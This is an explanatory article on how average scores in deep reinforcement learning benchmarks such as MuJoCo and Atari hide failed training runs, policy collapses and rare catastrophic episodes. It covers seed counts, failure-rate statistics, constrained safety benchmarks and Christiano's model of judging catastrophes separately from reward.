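# How average scores on MuJoCo and Atari can hide rare catastrophic failures in deep reinforcement learning

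## Training runs, episodes and returns

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network controls a simulated robot, a game character or some other system and receives a numerical reward based on what happens. A learning algorithm then adjusts the network so that it collects more reward. Researchers compare these algorithms mostly by their average scores on simulated robot tasks, which run on the physics engine MuJoCo, and on old Atari video games. Results vary widely between training attempts, and an average can look respectable even when some attempts failed completely.

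In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained the PPO algorithm 100 times on pendulum-swingup, a task in which a weak motor has to swing a pole upright and keep it there. PPO learned the task in about 70 runs and scored close to zero in the other 30. The average learning curve (score plotted against amount of training) settles between the two groups, and no single run followed it. Even the band of one standard deviation that researchers often draw around the mean did not reach down to the failed runs. A reader of that plot would think PPO learns the task moderately well and would not see that it failed in almost a third of runs.

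### How training turns random behaviour into a policy

The agent is the part of the system that makes decisions, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action, then receives a reward as the environment moves to a new state. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions, here a neural network. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state until the task ends or time runs out, and the return is the sum of the rewards in that episode.

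Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, write the goal of training as maximising

J(π) = E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T],

where π is the policy, R₁ to R_T are the rewards of one episode, and E stands for the average over all the episodes that the policy might produce. (Many algorithms also discount later rewards slightly.) The goal is therefore itself an average. A policy that earns 900 in every episode and a policy that earns 1,000 nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time have the same expected return, and nothing in the formula favours the steadier one.

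A training run starts from a network with random weights, so the agent's first actions are close to random. The agent acts for a while and records what happens. The algorithm then changes the weights to make actions that led to better returns than expected more likely, and the cycle repeats with the changed policy. In Tanaka and Mahmood's experiments, a PPO run lasted 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes on the pendulum task.

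Researchers then score the policy over some more episodes, so a published number usually averages over both episodes and training runs. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, trained for 1,000 episodes per run, evaluated each policy over ten episodes, and repeated this with 10 or 40 seeds. A seed is the number that initialises a run's random choices, so "40 seeds" means 40 training runs.

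### The benchmarks and the algorithms

MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact) calculates how jointed bodies move and collide. The Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page, in the documentation for the widely used Gymnasium library, lists eleven standard tasks. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forward. Walker2d has a two-legged robot that has to walk, HalfCheetah a two-dimensional, cheetah-like robot that has to run, and Humanoid a three-dimensional figure that has to run. Within a task, every episode starts from the same pose with a little random noise added.

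These robots are not very realistic. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the models date from around 2012, before modern robotics, yet hundreds if not thousands of papers have used them, and the best algorithms can now solve even the hardest tasks.

The DeepMind Control Suite is a second set of tasks on the same physics engine. As Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) explain in *DeepMind Control Suite*, nearly every task gives a reward between 0 and 1 per step and every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so returns run from 0 to 1,000. In the suite's pendulum task, the motor has a sixth of the strength needed to lift the pole from a motionless horizontal position, so the policy has to build up momentum over several swings. The reward is 1 when the pole is within 30 degrees of vertical and 0 everywhere else. A policy that never happens to reach that zone gets no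 reward, and the algorithm has no successful attempt to learn from. That may be why the runs split so sharply into two groups.

The Atari games come from the Arcade Learning Environment, which runs Atari 2600 games in an emulator. According to Hugging Face's *Atari Environment*, it covers more than 100 games, including Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The agent usually sees only the pixels on the screen and chooses among joystick movements and button presses.

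Five algorithms come up repeatedly in research on these benchmarks:

- PPO (proximal policy optimization) gathers a batch of experience with the current policy, updates the policy on it several times, and limits how far each round of updates can shift the probability of an action.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) stores past experience and reuses it, and gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions varied.
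- TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) trains two networks to predict returns and uses the lower prediction, because a single network tends to overestimate.
- DQN (deep Q-network) predicts the return that would follow each available action and normally takes the action with the highest prediction.
- Rainbow is DQN with several later improvements added, such as replaying the more informative experiences more often.

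Researchers test PPO on both MuJoCo and Atari, SAC and TD3 mainly on MuJoCo, and DQN and Rainbow on Atari. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PPO as the state of the art among on-policy methods, which learn only from the current policy's own experience.

### Where the randomness comes from

Two runs of the same algorithm with the same settings can differ for several reasons. The network starts from random weights. The agent explores by taking random actions. Algorithms that store experience draw random samples ("minibatches") from it for each update. The environment may itself be random. Graphics processors (GPUs) also do not always carry out the same calculation in the same way, which can cause tiny rounding differences even if everything else is identical.

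Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these sources separately. They built a version of DQN that controlled all of them and trained it on Breakout five times, which gave five identical runs. They then let one source vary at a time, again with five runs each, and tested every policy on 100 episodes. To vary the environment, they used "sticky actions", a feature of the newer Arcade Learning Environment that repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of taking the new one. The table gives the scores at the end of training.

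| Only source of randomness | Mean score | Standard deviation across runs | Standard deviation as % of mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 146.7 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Sampling of training data | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% |
| Exploration | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% |
| Environment (sticky actions) | 29.0 | 10.9 | 38% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% |

Five runs per row are too few to trust the order of the rows. Nagarajan and colleagues could not establish, for example, that initial weights matter more than exploration. The GPU row is the most surprising because only rounding errors set its runs apart. For tens of thousands of steps, these errors were too small to change any action. Once one action changed, the two agents saw different game situations, trained on different data and became increasingly different.

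Ordinary supervised learning has no such feedback loop, because the training data stay the same whatever the network does. Tanaka and Mahmood also trained image classifiers and an object detector 100 times each, and found little variation in accuracy and no collapsed runs.

The last row of the table shows that initial weights alone can make runs diverge, but they do not determine how a run will turn out, because other sources of randomness can still raise or lower its score. On five robot tasks from the Control Suite, Bjorck and colleagues started pairs of runs from the same weights and the same initial experience and let everything else vary. They found almost no correlation between the two scores in a pair. Nagarajan and colleagues ran their deterministic program on two different machines and got two different learning curves, so researchers also cannot list "bad seeds" and avoid them.

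Averaging a handful of runs does not remove the problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two average curves differed significantly on a standard statistical test (p = 0.0016), even though both came from the same algorithm.

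### Failed runs and failing episodes

A "bad run" can mean a training run that never learns, one that learns and then collapses, or a single bad episode by a policy that normally does well. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) similarly distinguishes reliability during training from the reliability of a finished policy.

The pendulum runs that stayed near zero are of the first kind. Bjorck and colleagues found others when they trained an agent 40 times to make a two-legged robot walk using camera images. The mean return was 769 out of 1,000, with a standard deviation of 350. Several runs had made no progress by the halfway point, and most of those never did. For comparison, if four runs in five scored 960 and the fifth scored zero, the mean would be 768 and the standard deviation 384.

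The paper traces the failures to the last step of the policy network, a function called tanh that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. In the failed runs, its inputs were so large that the output stayed near one end of the range. The function is almost flat there, so adjusting the weights hardly changed the actions, and learning stalled. Most runs began in this state but escaped it. Three changes together, including one that keeps the inputs from growing too large, raised the mean to 964 and cut the standard deviation to 6.

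When training takes place in simulation, a failed run wastes the money spent on computing. Whoever is training the agent can see the failure in the run's score, discard the run and start again. The failure is more serious for someone who reads the published average, budgets for a single run and gets a bad one. If the agent is learning on a physical robot, poor behaviour during training is itself a safety problem, as Tanaka and Mahmood point out.

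Collapse after successful learning has a different cause. Moalla and colleagues trained PPO on six Atari games and four MuJoCo tasks, and performance collapsed in three of the games and three of the tasks. During training, more and more neurons in the policy network's last hidden layer stopped responding to the input, until the network produced the same nearly random distribution over actions in every state. PPO's limit on the size of updates is meant to prevent such sudden damage, but it stopped working as the network deteriorated. The runs did not recover because the network had also lost much of its ability to learn. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a more gradual decline in PPO's scores on several MuJoCo tasks as training continues.

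A collapse also harms the developer, though often less, because a checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved earlier in training) may still work well. Finding that checkpoint takes effort, and Chan and colleagues note that unstable algorithms need more frequent saving and testing, which can be expensive. If a system keeps learning after it goes into service, the decline affects users before anyone can go back to an earlier copy.

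Even when nothing has gone visibly wrong in training, a fixed policy with a high average score can fall or lose a game because of an unusual starting position or an unlucky sequence of events. Averaging over episodes can also hide large changes during training. Nagarajan and colleagues tracked their DQN agent's score separately from each of 100 starting positions and found that every one of these scores swung sharply from one checkpoint to the next.

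A failed episode that loses some points in a benchmark could, in real use, be a catastrophic failure, an outcome so bad that one instance outweighs many ordinary successes. The people harmed are those using the system or standing near it. Discarding failed training runs does not protect them, because the policy that fails this way comes from a run that researchers had counted as a success.

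## What the benchmarks score and what papers report

In the standard suites, a failed episode usually loses no more points than a good episode would have earned. A policy that fails completely in one episode out of 1,000 therefore loses about 0.1% of its average score, however much harm the same failure would do in real use.

### What a fall costs a simulated robot

The scoring rules for Hopper, listed on the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, are typical. At each time step, the robot earns 1 point for staying upright, plus points equal to its forward speed, minus a tiny penalty for using its motors. The episode ends after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the torso drops too low or tilts by more than about 11 degrees. A fall carries no penalty beyond the loss of the points the robot would have earned in the remaining steps.

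A fall therefore loses more points the earlier it happens. The page lists 3,800 as the threshold score for the task, or about 3.8 points per step. At that rate, a fall halfway through the episode loses 1,900 points and a fall ten steps before the end loses 38, even if the robot hits the ground equally hard. Suppose a policy scores 3,800 in 19 episodes and falls halfway through the twentieth. Its average is 3,705. A policy that never falls but hops 4% more slowly ranks lower, with an average of about 3,690.

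The return also doesn't show how an episode ended. Henderson and colleagues found that DDPG, an older algorithm on which TD3 builds, learned on Hopper only to survive until the time limit, which earns about 1,000 points. A robot that hops at full speed and falls after 260 steps scores about the same. According to the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, versions of OpenAI Gym (the predecessor of Gymnasium) before 0.26 also gave the same end-of-episode signal for a fall and a time limit.

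The table compares Hopper with three other tasks, using the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, *Humanoid* and *Half Cheetah* pages. Heights are in the simulator's units.

| Task | What ends an episode early | Points per step for staying upright | Random variation at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Torso below 0.7 or tilted by more than 0.2 radians | 1 | ±0.005 |
| Walker2d | Torso outside 0.8–2.0 or tilted by more than 1 radian | 1 | ±0.005 |
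| Humanoid | Torso outside 1.0–2.0 | 5 | ±0.01 |
| HalfCheetah | Nothing | None | About ±0.1 |

Humanoid deducts points for strong contact forces, but at most 10 per step, which the robot earns back by standing upright for two steps. In version 4 of the task, a bug kept this deduction at zero.

HalfCheetah has no rule about falling. The reward is the robot's forward speed minus a penalty for motor use, and every episode runs for 1,000 steps. Flipping onto its back lowers the robot's score only to the extent that it slows the robot down. Returns can be negative because running backward earns negative points. In Henderson and colleagues' tests, PPO averaged −1,180 over five runs with one network size, compared with 2,201 with the default size. A few ordinary episodes are enough to offset a score that low in an average.

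The DeepMind Control Suite penalizes failure even less. *dm_control* (2020), a later description of the suite, explains that its tasks have no terminal states, so a robot that falls can lie on the ground until time runs out. Nearly every task has no negative rewards, so the worst possible return is zero. The paper's rule of thumb is that a score below 800 out of 1,000 is clearly suboptimal. A policy that scores 950 in nine episodes and zero in the tenth averages 855, which is above that threshold.

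Some benchmarks penalize falls. In BipedalWalker, a Gym task outside the MuJoCo suite, the agent loses 100 points for falling and earns more than 300 for walking to the far end, according to the documentation page *BipedalWalker v2*. One successful walk still offsets three falls, so a catastrophic failure would need a far larger penalty.

### What a lost life costs in Atari

Atari rewards follow each game's own scoring rules. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page shows that the emulator reports the number of lives left separately from the reward, so in a typical game losing a life doesn't reduce the score. It only brings the end of the game closer, so the player misses out on later points, as on Hopper. An agent that has already scored heavily may lose very little.

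Training and testing can use different rules for when an episode ends. According to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), DQN and Rainbow treated the first lost life as the end of an episode in training but played on until the game was over in testing. The training rule makes losing a life much worse for the agent, because no reward can follow it. *Dopamine* (2018), which introduced a software framework, found that this rule helps in some of the simpler games. It also cites earlier work showing that the rule hurts in others, because the agent cannot learn what happens after it loses a life. The framework leaves the rule off by default.

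A related option tells the algorithm that a life has been lost but lets the game continue. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) tested training with and without this information and concluded that results from the two settings are not comparable. A reader who wants to know how an agent handles lost lives therefore has to check the training settings as well as the score.

Another common setting replaces every reward with its sign, and EnvPool, a library for running many environments at once, offers it as an option. A gain of 1,000 points and a gain of 1 point both become +1, and every loss becomes −1. This clipping can make training more stable, but an algorithm trained this way cannot learn that one loss is much worse than another.

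### Nearly identical starting positions

A test can only reveal failures in situations that the policy meets. On Hopper and Walker2d, random noise in the starting state shifts each position and velocity by at most 0.005, which is about 0.3 degrees for a joint angle. HalfCheetah allows shifts of up to about 6 degrees. The task descriptions list no other source of randomness, such as a push, a slippery patch or a weakened motor.

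All 100 episodes in a test therefore start from almost the same pose. The results can still differ, because small differences grow quickly in an unstable task like Hopper, but the episodes cover only situations that the policy reaches from that pose. A walking policy might never have to recover from a stumble in testing, and its average score would then not measure whether it can.

Atari games have even less variety by default. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) points out that each game starts in the same state and the same actions always lead to the same outcome. An agent can therefore score highly by memorising a good sequence of actions without reacting to the screen.

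The first of two common ways to add variety is to begin each episode with a random number of "no-ops", or steps in which the agent does nothing. EnvPool's default maximum is 30. This allows only about 30 different openings, so a policy with no randomness of its own would play at most about 30 different games, however many episodes the researcher ran.

The second is sticky actions, which *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* recommends. The environment occasionally repeats the agent's previous action, so the agent must cope with small disturbances throughout the game. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* reports that sticky actions drastically reduce the scores of agents that exploit determinism, without hurting more robust policies such as DQN's. But in the Breakout experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues, DQN's score fell sharply with sticky actions.

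Not all Atari environments use sticky actions. The Farama Foundation maintains two versions of each game. Version 5 uses sticky actions, as recommended, but the version the foundation describes as the most popular does not. Even with sticky actions, the agent faces many small errors in how its actions are carried out rather than a rare, unfamiliar situation.

### How one score can cover many games

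Atari games use very different point scales, so researchers usually convert raw scores to human-normalised scores before combining them:

normalised score = (agent's score − random play) / (human score − random play).

The human-normalized score used for Atari gives random play 0 and the human reference player 1. It has no upper limit, so an agent can score far above 1 in games it can keep playing almost indefinitely.

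*MHWA* (2026) shows what can happen when these scores are combined. It trains a model on recorded play of 14 Atari games, using three seeds, and tests each resulting policy on 16 episodes per game. The normalised scores and averages below are calculated from the raw scores for each seed, which are in an appendix. The last row is the paper's own summary, the interquartile mean (IQM), which averages the middle half of the results.

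| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis, raw score | 3,320,456 | 1,078,588 | 673,156 |
| Atlantis, normalised | 204.5 | 65.9 | 40.8 |
| Zaxxon, raw score | 700 | 2,800 | 0 |
| Zaxxon, normalised | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Mean over all 14 games | 15.6 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Mean without Atlantis | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.97 |
| IQM over all 14 games | 0.837 | 0.922 | 0.844 |

On Atlantis, random play scores 12,850 and the human reference is 29,028. The agents score so far above this range that this one game determines most of their overall mean. Seed 0's overall mean is four times seed 2's, but the two are close when Atlantis is excluded.

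Zaxxon shows the opposite problem, a complete failure that barely changes the mean. The policy from seed 2 averaged zero points, less than the 32.5 for random play. Scoring zero instead of the human level lowers the overall mean by only 1/14, or about 0.07, far less than the swings caused by Atlantis. The IQM does not reveal the failure either, since seed 2 has a slightly higher IQM than seed 0, which scored 700 on Zaxxon.

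The paper's main results table gives only the average over three seeds for each game. The Zaxxon average is 1,167, although one run scored zero, and the Atlantis average is about 1.69 million, far from the score of any single run. The comparison model, JOWA-70M, was just as uneven when the same researchers retrained it with three seeds. Its Atlantis scores ranged from about 126,000 to 3.17 million, and one of its Zaxxon runs also scored zero. Readers can find these failures because the appendix lists the scores for every seed, but many papers report only the combined scores.

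### How many runs papers report

Henderson and colleagues listed the number of runs behind the results in seven influential papers published between 2015 and 2017. Three papers used five runs, one used three, and the PPO paper used between three and nine. Of the other two, one reported only its top five runs and the other only its top two or three. Reporting only the best runs is worse than using a small sample, because it leaves out failures even if the researchers saw them.

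The same review compared the statistics that six papers published for HalfCheetah and Hopper. Only one paper reported a standard error, and two reported a maximum return, which does not show how often an algorithm fails.

By 2021, the number of runs had not changed much. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues wrote that three to ten runs were common. On Atari 100k, a benchmark that limits agents to two or three hours of play per game, most published results came from three or five runs. One reason for the small numbers is that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games, with the standard amount of training, take over 1,000 days of GPU time.

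Agarwal and colleagues also found that some papers still reported the highest score reached during training or across several runs, instead of the score at the end of training. This made an algorithm called CURL appear to beat DER, a version of Rainbow designed to learn from less data. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its results were far above those published for CURL.

Recent papers vary widely in how many seeds they use. *Beyond The Rainbow* used three seeds for its test of life information and one for a test without sticky actions, and warned readers to treat the one-seed result with caution. *MHWA* used three seeds in 2026, although it printed the individual results and a confidence interval. In the same year, a robot benchmark called CRAX used ten, and Tanaka and Mahmood used 100 because they were studying variation between runs. These examples do not establish what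 is typical in 2026, but they show that three-seed comparisons still appear. With three runs, a failure that affects one run in ten will usually not show up.

### Benchmarks that count safety violations separately

Some benchmarks avoid the problem of small penalties by giving the agent a reward for doing the task and a separate "cost" for breaking a safety rule. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduced a recent example built on a GPU version of MuJoCo. Depending on the task, a robot incurs a cost when it hits an obstacle, exceeds a speed limit or steps into a hazard zone. In one walking task, falling also incurs a cost, unlike in Hopper.

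Formally, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises V(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d, where V is the expected total reward, C is the expected total cost and d is the limit. A high reward cannot offset an expected cost above d, whereas it can when a designer simply subtracts the cost from the reward. Tomilin and colleagues also tested the subtraction method. On average, it kept the cost within the limit in half of the environments, compared with 96% for PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the weight on safety during training but was more cautious and did not reach high rewards.

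Measuring cost separately from reward can expose behaviour that a reward score would miss. In one navigation episode, ordinary PPO reached 33 goals by driving straight through the hazards. CRPO, an algorithm that switches to reducing cost whenever the estimated cost exceeds the limit, reached 31 goals while avoiding most of the hazards.

The cost, however, is still an average. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its cost per episode, averaged over 128 test episodes, is below 25. Suppose one policy has a cost of 20 in every episode, while another has no cost in 49 episodes and a cost of 1,000 in the fiftieth, as might happen if a robot lost control. Both policies have an average cost of 20, so both count as safe.

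Tomilin and colleagues describe a limit on expected total cost as the most widely adopted approach, and list the lack of other safety measures as a limitation of their evaluation. A benchmark could instead limit the probability of a high-cost episode, or require the policy to stay within the limit almost without exception. Either rule would treat the two policies in the example differently. Checking a policy for rare failures would take many more test episodes than checking its average cost.

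### What the standard suites were built to do

Tassa and colleagues intended the Control Suite as performance benchmarks for learning agents, with similar reward scales so that learning curves would be easy to read and combine. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* describes a primary goal of the Atari benchmark as evaluating an agent's general ability to learn. Neither Hopper nor Breakout was designed to test safety, so it would be unfair to criticise them for testing it poorly.

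Several of the features that hide failures also help researchers compare algorithms. Similar starting positions make the comparison less noisy. A limited penalty for falling keeps a few early accidents from dominating the score while the agent is still learning to stand. Fixed tasks let researchers compare a new algorithm with older ones. A developer who wants to put a walking robot near people would need a different test anyway, one that includes that robot's own hazards and a penalty that reflects the harm.

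This defence works well for failing episodes, because a high Hopper score was never meant to certify that a policy is safe. It works much less well for failed training runs, because these benchmarks are supposed to measure the learning method. PPO's frequent failure to learn the pendulum task, for example, is a fact about the method. The scoring rules allow researchers to report such failures by running more seeds and publishing the result of each one, although the computing bill may be high on Atari.

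## The chance of never seeing a rare failure

If an algorithm fails in one training run out of ten, most studies with five seeds will not contain a single failed run. Suppose that each run fails with probability p and that the runs are independent, so the result of one tells us nothing about the others. Each run avoids failure with probability 1 − p, and the chance that all n runs avoid it is that number multiplied by itself n times:

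P(no failure in n runs) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each training run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10% and five runs with different seeds, this is 0.9⁵, or 59%. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure, a researcher needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). That is 29 runs if p = 10% and 299 if p = 1%.

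| True failure rate | No failure in 3 runs | In 5 runs | In 20 runs | In 100 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 17% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 9 |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 95% | 82% | 37% | 299 |

The top row matches PPO's failure rate on the pendulum task in Tanaka and Mahmood's experiments. About a third of three-seed studies would miss even a failure that common. Most researchers could not do the 299 runs in the bottom row. At the rate Agarwal and colleagues gave for Atari, that many runs on each game would take about 60,000 days of GPU time.

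The formula also works for episodes of a fixed policy, with p as the chance that an episode fails. Episodes take much less compute than training runs, but running more episodes cannot replace training more policies. Suppose one training run in ten produces a policy that falls in half of its episodes, while all other policies never fall. A researcher trains five policies and tests each for 100 episodes. On average, 5% of the 500 episodes should end in a fall, and if the episodes were independent, the chance of seeing no falls would be less than one in 100 billion. The actual chance is 59%, because episodes of the same policy are not independent and the researcher trained only five policies.

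### What a clean record proves

The same formula gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive it for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect in question. They look for the failure rate u at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

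(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This upper bound is about 45% after five clean runs, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. Five clean runs rule out only very high failure rates, but that can still be useful if the alternative fails often enough. In Carter and Woolson's example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug lose some hearing permanently. If seven patients take the drug with an additional protective treatment and none loses hearing, doctors can be 90% confident that the rate with the added treatment is below 31%.

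For samples larger than 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on an event's rate at about 3/n when the event never occurs in n trials. A policy that completes 1,000 test episodes without falling could still fall in about three of every 1,000 episodes.

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule of three can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Someone who has seen hundreds of clean runs of a very similar algorithm can reasonably expect a rate far below 45%, but the evidence for that comes from the earlier runs, not the five new ones.

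A record with no failures also depends on how carefully researchers looked for them. A researcher who checks only the returns on Hopper could easily count a late fall as a success.

### How a tie can look like a clear win

Suppose algorithm A scores 900 in every training run. Algorithm B scores 1,000 in 95% of runs and −1,000 in the other 5%. B's true mean is 0.95 × 1,000 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 900, the same as A's. A study with five seeds would get one of these results for B:

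| Failed runs among five | Chance | B's average | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 1,000 | B leads by 100 |
| One | 20% | 600 | A leads by 300 |
| Two or more | 2% | 200 or less | A leads by at least 700 |

A and B would not tie in any five-seed study. B's results would average 900 over many studies, so the sample mean is unbiased. But a reader usually sees only one study, and B would rank first in about three out of four.

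The spread between runs doesn't reveal the risk either. B's true standard deviation is 436, but a sample without failures has a standard deviation of zero. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) describes a milder version of this problem for bell-shaped data, where five runs understate the standard deviation by about 6% on average and can easily understate it by 40%.

Researchers can use the standard deviation from a small pilot study to decide how many seeds they need. Colas and colleagues did this for two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah and calculated that with five seeds they would have a 51% chance of missing a difference of 1,382 points, and with ten seeds a 19% chance. If the pilot happens to contain no failed runs, researchers who rely on this calculation will use too few seeds.

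Colas and colleagues advise using at least 20 runs in the pilot. For algorithm B, 20 runs would still contain no failures 36% of the time and exactly one failure 38% of the time. Exactly one failure gives the correct average of 900.

With enough extra runs, researchers will eventually find that A and B have the same mean, which solves the problem of a sample that misses the failures. But even a precise estimate of the true mean is the wrong measure for someone who can train only once and would much rather have a certain 900 than risk −1,000.

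### When one failure outweighs 100 million successes

A rare failure can still lower the true mean substantially if it is severe enough, but then the sample mean can be badly wrong. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car company that decides one accident caused by its car would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving.

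If each faultless mile counts as +1 and each accident as −100 million, a car that causes an accident with probability p per mile has an expected value of about 1 − 100,000,000p per mile. This is negative whenever p is above one in 100 million, in which case the company should keep the car off the road.

A car that causes one accident every 50 million miles on average has a true value of −1 per mile. It has an 82% chance of causing no accident in a test drive of 10 million miles, in which case the company would measure a perfect +1 per mile.

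Uesato and colleagues conclude that the company would have to test-drive the car for at least 100 million miles. That many clean miles would give only 63% confidence that the accident rate is below the break-even point, and 95% confidence takes about 300 million. (Their appendix states that 2/p trials have more than a 50% chance of showing no failure, but the formula gives about 14%.)

Benchmark scores avoid this difficulty because their range is narrow. Uesato and colleagues use a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, to show how the range affects the number of episodes that is sure to be enough:

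n = a² ln(1/δ) / (2ε²),

where a is the range of possible returns, ε is the error the researcher will accept and δ is the chance of a larger one. On a Control Suite task, where returns run from 0 to 1,000, about 600 episodes are enough to be 95% confident that a policy's true mean is no more than 50 points below its measured mean. If one failure can cost 100 million times as much as a normal episode earns, a grows by a factor of 100 million and n by a factor of 10¹⁶. The inequality uses nothing except the range, so it is very cautious. The company needs far fewer miles if it only wants to bound the accident rate.

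Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* does that calculation for deaths on US roads, where human drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars have a lower rate, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. The paper concludes that test drives alone could not prove the cars were safe enough before release.

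Autonomous cars have since covered about that distance. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) puts the company's total at more than 200 million miles in August 2026, and *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reported 271 million a month later. Waymo calculates that its robotaxis had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. But these cars were already driving on public roads without a driver, so the record shows how safe they were after release and could not have informed the decision to release them.

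### Judging catastrophes separately from reward

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a model of learning that separates catastrophes from the reward. He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are not willing to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian.

In this model, each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of everything the agent observed and did. A separate judge, which could be a person, decides whether the transcript is catastrophic. A transcript is catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision in a plausible situation that people could fairly expect it to handle.

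The judge can examine invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can begin before the agent acts in the world. Once the agent is acting, there is no time to ask the judge, and a single catastrophic transcript in the real world counts as failure of the whole system. Christiano measures a learning algorithm by the probability of such a failure and the total reward if none occurs. A high reward cannot make up for a high probability of catastrophe. In Christiano's model, unlike under the cost limit in CRAX, harmless episodes cannot offset a catastrophic one.

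The model assumes that some policy never causes a catastrophe, whatever the environment does. That assumption would be false if the judge looked only at outcomes, because an environment could produce a terrible outcome no matter what the agent did. So either the judge has to consider whether the agent's decision was at fault, or the model has to include limits on what the environment can do.

Christiano argues against relying on average performance because a powerful system could do irreversible damage very quickly. A system that performs well on average in training may still fail with a small probability or in situations that training did not cover.

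Averages are still enough in some settings. *Low stakes alignment* calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Developers can then let the system make mistakes, collect the new data and retrain it before the mistakes do much harm. Let ρ be the largest loss one decision can cause, k the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, relative to a system that does what people want, to roughly ρk√T. The average loss per decision is then about ρk/√T, which shrinks as T grows.

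With ρ = 1 and k = 100, the average loss falls to about 0.1 after a million decisions. If one decision can cause a loss of 100 million, as in the driving example, it takes 10²⁰ decisions to bring the average loss down to 1, which makes the guarantee useless in practice.

By this definition, training a robot in MuJoCo is low-stakes, because a simulated fall harms nobody and the robot can try again. Average return is a reasonable goal there.

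### Can the reward include the price of failure?

One reply to Christiano is that a separate judge is unnecessary, because if the reward includes a large enough penalty for failure, the policy with the highest expected return will also be the one people want. This works for algorithms A and B. If a failed run is as bad as a score of −3,000, B's mean drops to 800 and A ranks first. It also works for the self-driving car, whose expected value was negative because the company had put a price on accidents.

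The reply does not cover every kind of failure. The reward reflects only what happens in an episode, so developers have to account separately for the money they lose when a training run fails.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which goals an agent can pursue by maximising expected reward. One condition, continuity, requires a break-even point. If a person prefers a successful trip to staying parked, and staying parked to a fatal crash, then some chance of a crash, with a successful trip otherwise, must be exactly as good to them as staying parked. Someone who will not accept any chance of a crash has no break-even point, so no finite penalty for crashing within an episode can represent that preference.

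Few people hold such a strict view, since people travel by car even though every journey carries some risk of death. Christiano's model also measures the probability of catastrophe and does not require it to be zero. A very large but finite penalty could therefore come close to what most people want.

Limits on average cost are harder to express as a reward. Suppose the average cost must stay below 25. Policy X has a reward of 10 and a cost of 20, while policy Y has a reward of 15 and a cost of 30, so only X is acceptable. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the policy runs, with no reward or cost if it doesn't. The average costs fall to 10 and 15, so both options are acceptable, and Y is better because it has the higher reward. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such limits can break another of their conditions, independence, which forbids this kind of reversal.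 *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that independence rules out goals that are sensitive to risk.

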